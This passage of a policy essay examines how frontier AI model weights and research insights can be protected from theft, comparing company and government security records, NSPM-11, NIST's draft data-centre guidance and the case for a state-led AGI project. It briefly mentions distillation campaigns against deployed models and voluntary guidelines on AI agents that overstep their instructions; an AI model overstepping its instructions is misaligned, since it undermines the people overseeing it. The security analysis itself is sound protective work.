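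RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people understand a whole method and few computers hold it. The divisions become stricter at each of RAND's insight security levels from ISL2 upwards. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, a programme against insider threats and separate network segments. At ISL4 and ISL5, an organisation may need isolated, shielded facilities, staff vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. RAND thinks some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

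These restrictions disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because engineers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. A researcher who doesn't know what another team tried may also repeat its failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that guarding only a handful of the best ideas would be enough, because valuable insights spread easily. An organisation also needs suitable security for its weights first, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

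Automated research could make insights somewhat easier to guard. If models run most of the experiments on an isolated network, fewer people need to know the results, though those who do could still leak them.

### What a company can buy and what needs the state

Most of the physical equipment is for sale. The table compares what a company can arrange alone with what a government could add.

| Need | What a company can get alone | What the state can add |
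|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, guards and entry controls | Official accreditation |
| Encrypted links between sites | Certified commercial devices from two different makers, used in series | NSA-certified devices, open only to the government and its contractors |
| Chips | Better security features, if it asks early enough | Anti-tamper technology and access to trusted factories |
| Staff vetting | Questionnaires, lawfully available records and interviews | Government records and new legal powers |
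| Warning of attacks | Commercial reports on hacking groups | Secret intelligence |
| Realistic tests | Commercial security testers | Testers who use the methods of state hackers |

The widest gap is in staff vetting. The SL5 standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and has everyone complete a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For the two most sensitive levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's old friend works for a foreign spy service. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor its staff.

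A security clearance would involve deeper vetting, but a company cannot get one just because its weights are valuable. The standard suggests classified contracts, information sharing with the government or a new law as ways to get one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for special vetting rules in a private industry. A vetting law for AI companies would be intrusive, so it should cover only the few people who could copy or change the weights.

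Governments also know things that companies can't find out. An intelligence agency may learn from an intercepted message that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends passing such warnings on quickly, including through classified briefings, and putting one federal agency in charge of supporting the industry. It also argues that officials need to know what unreleased models can do, because otherwise foreign hackers might find out first. The benefits would depend on how much the agencies were willing to share, since a warning kept vague to protect its source may not give a company enough detail to act on.

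Finally, only a state can tap a suspect's phone, make arrests or threaten the country behind a theft. These powers make it riskier to attack a server, although they do not secure the server itself.

### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

The US government has ordered its officials to offer some of this help. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The aim is to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

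- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies could not do alone;
- better physical security and cybersecurity at data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

The officials had to develop partnerships by 3 October 2026, but every item on the list is optional and companies can refuse. It is unconfirmed whether any partnerships followed. The NSA was to act through its AI Security Center. That center is probably the "Super Intelligence Security Center" named in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines on AI agents that overstep their instructions.

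Help with vetting could be the most valuable item because companies have no good substitute. However, section 4(c) does not specify whether this help means advice on interview questions or a search of government records. A memorandum also cannot override the laws that restrict access to those records.

The section could help both private and joint projects, because strengthening a commercial partner's security would protect the copies of a model that the laboratory does not control.

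### A national programme for SL5

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, has proposed a much larger effort. The White House would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. For example, the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to prove mathematically that AI software lacks certain flaws. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them as a hostile state would, using secret software flaws, break-ins and deception.

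The most expensive part is a new kind of data centre. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state. The government would first study whether such a facility is feasible, then build small pilots that run models but do not train them. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories.

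The case for public money is that companies underinvest in security. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in the meantime. A company that spent heavily on security might also fall behind rivals that did not. Nevo wants the tools for SL5 to be ready so that the country can use them quickly if a model turns out to be strategically important, but he does not want to impose SL5 on anyone yet.

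That approach avoids slowing companies down now, but it may protect a model too late. Nevo suggests that a pilot site could be an emergency refuge for a model that proves dangerous after training. By then, a spy might already have copied the model from the ordinary data centre where it was trained. The refuge would still protect later versions, and it would be far better than having nowhere to put them. But a developer that expects a model to need SL5 should train it under SL5 from the start.

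The programme is still a proposal. Section 4(c) allows for several of its smaller parts, such as sharing intelligence and joint exercises, but does not require anyone to build the data centres.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST is also working on guidance for data centres. It published an initial draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026. Comments closed on 25 September, and no final version is known as of early December. The draft is voluntary for private companies.

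The new framework for AI data centre security follows the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and examines how AI differs. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the threats it covers include tenants who share a machine, dishonest insiders, poisoned data, distillation and attacks on the links between data centres that train a model together. The proposed safeguards include close monitoring of the gateway between users and the model, repeated identity checks, and human approval before a model goes into service.

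Guo and Tomlinson divide responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, but concentrate on the operator. This division would be useful at a site like Portsmouth, where those may be different organisations. Their draft, SP 800-239, leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. The SL5 standard's longest preparation times are in these areas, so SP 800-239 alone could not protect a model from a determined state.

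Wiley expects the final version to find its way into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

### What makes organisations follow security rules?

Even a good standard needs someone to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also drew on earlier research and interviews with experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study found that successful systems need four elements, and that where one was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common.

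The RAND study is about private developers, but its four elements are a useful test for public and joint projects too. The last column applies them to the arrangements in force in early December 2026.

| Element | What it requires | A weak point in public and joint projects |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with the authority, money and experts to run the system | No single body is responsible for a model that moves between a company, a laboratory and an agency |
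| Security requirements | Clear expectations for what to protect and how | The public rules for agencies contain no specific standard for weights |
| Verification | Audits, inspections and reports | The defence department has suspended outside assessments of its suppliers |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as a contract | Nobody can fine an agency, and withdrawing a system may hurt the agency's own work |

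Money alone would not keep a model from a hostile state. An agency could build an SL5 data centre and still have its model stolen through a partner that nobody inspects.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compare four ways to improve private developers' security. Congress could require every high-risk developer to meet security standards, enforced by government inspectors and penalties. The government could require developers to get a security authorisation before selling to agencies, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services. The industry could certify its own members. Or companies could continue to regulate themselves with some government help, which is roughly what section 4(c) offers. They expect the first option to give the most security and impose the largest burden, and the last to give the least security. These ratings are their judgements, since nobody has tried the first three options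 on frontier AI.

An authorisation for federal sales fits public projects most easily because it needs no new law. It would cover the model's suppliers, and could cover their research servers as well as the government's copy. But companies could avoid it by not selling to the government, so officials could not make it too strict without losing suppliers they need. It also would not cover a tenant on federal land that sells nothing to the government, so the requirements would have to be in the lease.

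## Is advanced AI safer from theft in government hands?

Governments have not been clearly better than AI companies at keeping secrets. Soviet spies stole design information for the atomic bomb while the United States was still building it, and the NSA and the CIA have both lost powerful hacking tools. AI companies have lost chip designs and research details. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from either. A state-led project could offer vetted staff and secret intelligence, but a government can give companies much of that help without taking over their work.

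### What governments have lost

People who want a state-led AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the wartime project. One of the most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949.

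Fuchs had been spying since 1941, when he worked on Britain's bomb project, and nobody identified him until American codebreakers read old Soviet messages in 1949. The main failure was vetting. The United States relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and Britain's security service had discounted evidence that he was a communist.

The project had also relaxed General Leslie Groves's rule that each scientist should know only what his job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves, who ran the project, to allow weekly meetings where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory. The meetings sped up the work but let any spy who attended learn more about it. An AI developer faces the same choice between faster research and better protection of its algorithmic insights.

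The NSA's loss became public in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting the agency's hacking tools online. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Reuters (2016) reported that investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. If so, the operative broke the basic rule of keeping classified material on approved machines.

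According to the digital rights group EFF (2016), the mistake happened about three years before the leak. The NSA learned of it soon afterwards but did not warn the companies whose products the tools could attack. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still did not know whether a hacker, an insider or both were responsible, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

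One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA had used it for five years, and that after the theft the agency warned Microsoft but not the public. In May 2017, a month after the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across England. Attackers could cause similar harm to bystanders with the stolen weights of a model that is good at hacking.

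More is known about the CIA's loss because the agency's own investigators wrote a damning report on it. In 2016 an employee copied tools and documents from the unit that builds the agency's hacking software. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them as "Vault 7", according to Schneier, in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The thief took at least 180 gigabytes. The CIA could not tell how much more was taken because it did not monitor users on the network that held much of the data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”*. The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach* puts the upper estimate at 34 terabytes.

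The investigators also found basic failures such as shared administrator passwords, unrestricted thumb drives, and a network that did not separate the different tools, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020). The unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The report criticized a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security" (Washington Times, 2020). Many AI companies have a similar culture.

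The 2012 insider threat policy already covered the CIA's classified networks, but nobody made this unit comply. If the upper estimate of the amount of data is right, someone could have copied more than thirty AI models of a terabyte each from that network without the CIA noticing.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service also got into the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency, NNSA, by hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, a commercial network management program from SolarWinds. The updates went out from March, and the affected agencies did not notice the code. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it in December while investigating a break-in to its own systems. The Energy Department said the code had reached only business networks, not those for essential national security work. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the hackers took from the department.

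The SolarWinds attack exposed a weakness in how agencies checked their software suppliers. That same month, the Government Accountability Office reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted all seven basic practices for managing risks from suppliers, and 14 had adopted none.

In July 2025, hackers entered NNSA's network through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaw since at least 7 July (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025). An Energy Department spokesman said the department was breached on 18 July (Cyber Daily, *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation*, 2025). The breach was public within five days. A person with knowledge of the matter knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear Weapons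 Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025).

No rule clearly failed in the SharePoint case, because Microsoft did not have a complete fix when the attack began. The department said the damage was small because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud, according to Israel National News. The flaw affected only copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers, so in this case a company's computers were safer than the government's.

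### What AI companies have lost

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He took designs, not model weights. Trial evidence showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At the time, he was setting up his own AI company in China.

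Ding's alleged methods were simple. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he pasted material into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's software for catching outgoing secrets missed this. While he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he seemed to be at work.

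Ding began the uploads in May 2022. Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* reports that Google's investigators noticed one in December 2023 but accepted his explanation. They discovered the rest after he resigned later that month. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google had only just learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Google's own controls failed, and no federal rule required the company to have any.

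A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction.

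The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges but reflects badly on Google's security. If a disorganised insider could go undetected for a year and a half at one of the world's richest technology companies, a trained spy might do much better.

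OpenAI's known loss was smaller. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). It is not publicly known how long the hacker had access. Executives told employees that April but not the public, and Fortune (2024) reports that they did not alert the FBI because they did not think a foreign government was involved. As at Google, no AI-specific security standard applied to the company.

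Unreleased weights have leaked from companies, though no leak of a frontier model has been confirmed. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, which Mistral had marked so that it could be traced. Both leaks came from outsiders whom the company had trusted with a copy, and any public project with many partners could face the same risk.

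The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved access to running models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the six companies made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, spreading them across many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique.

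Anthropic had already counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to three of the same companies. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Even if the accusations are correct, these incidents did not involve stealing weights. A government model with no public users would be much less exposed to distillation.

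In April 2026, members of a private online forum got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems, so this was unauthorised use and not a known theft of weights.

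### Why the two records are hard to compare

Foreign spies have pursued American military secrets for more than 80 years, but AI companies' models have been worth a comparable effort only recently. A government also keeps far more secrets than an AI company, in far more places, so it would probably lose more of them even if its security were equally good. Governments have only a short record of guarding advanced commercial models. Los Alamos, for example, has held a copy of OpenAI's o3 since May 2025.

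Secrecy makes the comparison harder. In none of these seven cases did the organisation that lost the information tell the public first.

| Case | Time before the organisation noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (Fuchs) | About five years after he reached Los Alamos | His arrest in Britain in 1950 |
| NSA hacking tools | Unconfirmed; reportedly soon after the mistake | The Shadow Brokers posted them |
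| CIA hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks published them |
| SolarWinds at the Energy Department | Up to nine months | A private security company's discovery, then press reports |
| SharePoint at NNSA | Days at most | An unnamed source told Bloomberg |
| Google (Ding) | About a year and a half | His indictment in March 2024 |
| OpenAI's messaging system | Unknown | *The New York Times*, more than a year after OpenAI told its staff |

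The NSA and CIA cases are famous because the people who had the files published them. A spy service that stole model weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. It could run the model in secret or use it only to improve its own models, so the absence of a similar model in public would not rule out theft. In a second-hand account to The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studied AI laboratories for the State Department, said one laboratory's security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no model like the laboratory's had appeared in China.

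Neither the federal incident rules nor California's law guarantees that the public will hear about stolen model weights, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that either side's security is good.

The known cases show weaknesses that governments and companies share. Trusted insiders were responsible for the losses at Los Alamos and the CIA, both government institutions, and at Google. Neither the CIA nor Google was watching closely enough to notice large transfers.

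### The case for one state-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The aim was to reach AGI before China. The commission proposed that Congress fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, rather than a government laboratory, and give AI supplies the highest defence priority so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders first. The recommendation did not explain how to keep the resulting AI from being stolen.

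Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published that June, that no private company could defend itself alone against a determined state. After the 2023 breach, he had sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China. In the essays, he said he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers working at a secure site. Companies would still take part, perhaps through a joint venture or in the way defence contractors do.

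A single centralised project could have fewer copies of its model to guard. Several companies now train models of similar value and run them in data centres around the world to serve millions of customers. One project without public customers could keep its weights at a few isolated sites and allow very little data out. This is probably the best security argument for centralising, but much of the benefit comes from not selling the model, and a private company could get some of it by keeping its best model for internal use.

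A government could vet and punish staff more easily. It could search intelligence files before hiring someone and classify weights it owned, so a thief would face the penalties for leaking national secrets. Ding got less than a year, while Joshua Schulte, the former CIA engineer behind the Vault 7 leak, got 40 years, though some of that was for unrelated crimes.

But Schulte and Fuchs both had clearances. SC Media quotes the CIA's investigators admitting that the agency failed to act on warning signs about people with access to its secrets. Vetting also creates files that spies want. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials linked the attack to China. Those records could help a foreign intelligence service find employees with debts or relatives abroad.

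A state-led project would get more direct intelligence support. The NSA could pass on a warning without first deciding how much a private company may know, and counterintelligence officers could work alongside the researchers.

### The case against

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by Forethought in December 2024, Davidson and Hadshar responded to the calls for centralisation. They leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, which could make it easier for a small group to seize control. They thought its effect on security was unclear. A single project might have better defences, but it would also be a more tempting target, and governments could help several projects improve their security instead.

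It is unclear whether merging AI companies into one project would make theft less likely. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and a foreign service makes one serious attempt on each, with an independent 20% chance of success each time. Its chance of stealing at least one model is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If the companies merge into one project with the same defences, the service can make all five attempts on that project, and its chance of success is still about 67%.

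Centralising therefore helps in this example only if it improves the defences or reduces the number of attempts. If better security cuts the chance of each attempt succeeding to 5%, the total chance of theft falls to about 23%. But the total is the same for five companies if the government can bring them all up to that standard. The comparison therefore depends on whether it can protect five organisations as well as one. Protecting one is cheaper, which matters because SL5 data centres are so expensive, but a thief who gets into a single project can take all of the country's advanced AI.

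A central project might also push rivals to move faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would be impossible to hide and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They expected rival states to spy on the project and, if it came close to a decisive advantage, to sabotage it. This objection is serious because a project built to prevent theft would face more attempts at theft and sabotage. Supporters can reply that the rivalry is already intense, and that the September 2026 accusations suggest Chinese companies are copying American models anyway. That is a fair point about distillation, but a state can put more of its best spies and hackers on a target it considers a military threat.

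Government control would also reduce outside scrutiny. Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from many of the people who should have overseen it, but not from the Soviet Union. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Allied atomic work for more than three years. A state AI project might likewise hide poor security from Congress more successfully than it hid its methods from spies. If it were the only project, Congress would also have no other developer to compare it with.

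Moving to one project would itself be risky. Companies would have to transfer weights, code and staff while the government was still building secure sites and processing clearances. Foreign employees who could not get clearances might leave and take valuable knowledge with them. Aschenbrenner argues that companies' security is poor. This is a reason to improve it before any merger, since spies could already have stolen the most important ideas by then.

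US policy divides AI work among many organisations rather than concentrating it in a single project. The Genesis Mission, launched by a November 2025 order that compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, spreads its work across national laboratories, universities and companies. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to use several AI suppliers. These choices preserve competition, but they also create more copies of models and give more people access to them.

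### Joint ventures and state security rules

A joint venture could combine a company's engineers with a government's guards. The company could build the model at a government site, as Aschenbrenner envisaged, or the government could own secure data centres and run them with companies, as Nevo proposes. Several companies could train their models in separate parts of the same site, which would give the state fewer places to defend without putting one group in charge of all frontier AI. But a successful attack on the site might expose every tenant's model, so each would need its own network and staff.

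Joint ventures also inherit the weaknesses of every organisation involved, which is CSIS's concern about the national laboratories. In the Mythos incident, a small example, outsiders got in through a contractor. A joint venture would need one set of rules for staff on both sides and one organisation with the authority to enforce them.

The other option is to leave projects private but make them follow state security rules. Defence contractors have worked this way for decades, with mixed results. Edward Snowden was working for a contractor when he copied NSA secrets in 2013. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He had taken hacking tools meant for the US government and its allies and sold them to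 a Russian broker. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned the broker's network under a law against stealing American trade secrets that it had not used before, according to Baker McKenzie.

Therefore, neither state rules nor state ownership solves the insider problem. Two measures that any owner could adopt would have made these thefts harder. Software that flagged bulk copying might have caught the CIA's thief and Ding within days. A rule that two people must approve any transfer would have forced Williams to find an accomplice.

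Private projects under state rules depend on outside inspection, since the CIA case shows that a requirement achieves little when nobody checks it. Inspectors would need clearances, technical skill and the power to stop a training run until the developer fixes a serious fault. Companies would object to the cost and delay, and a government that depends on their models might hesitate to stop their training runs.

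Even so, this approach leaves governments more room to correct a mistake. If inspections showed that companies could not protect their models, Congress could still move the most dangerous work to a state site. Breaking up a central project would be much harder once its leaders controlled the country's only frontier model.
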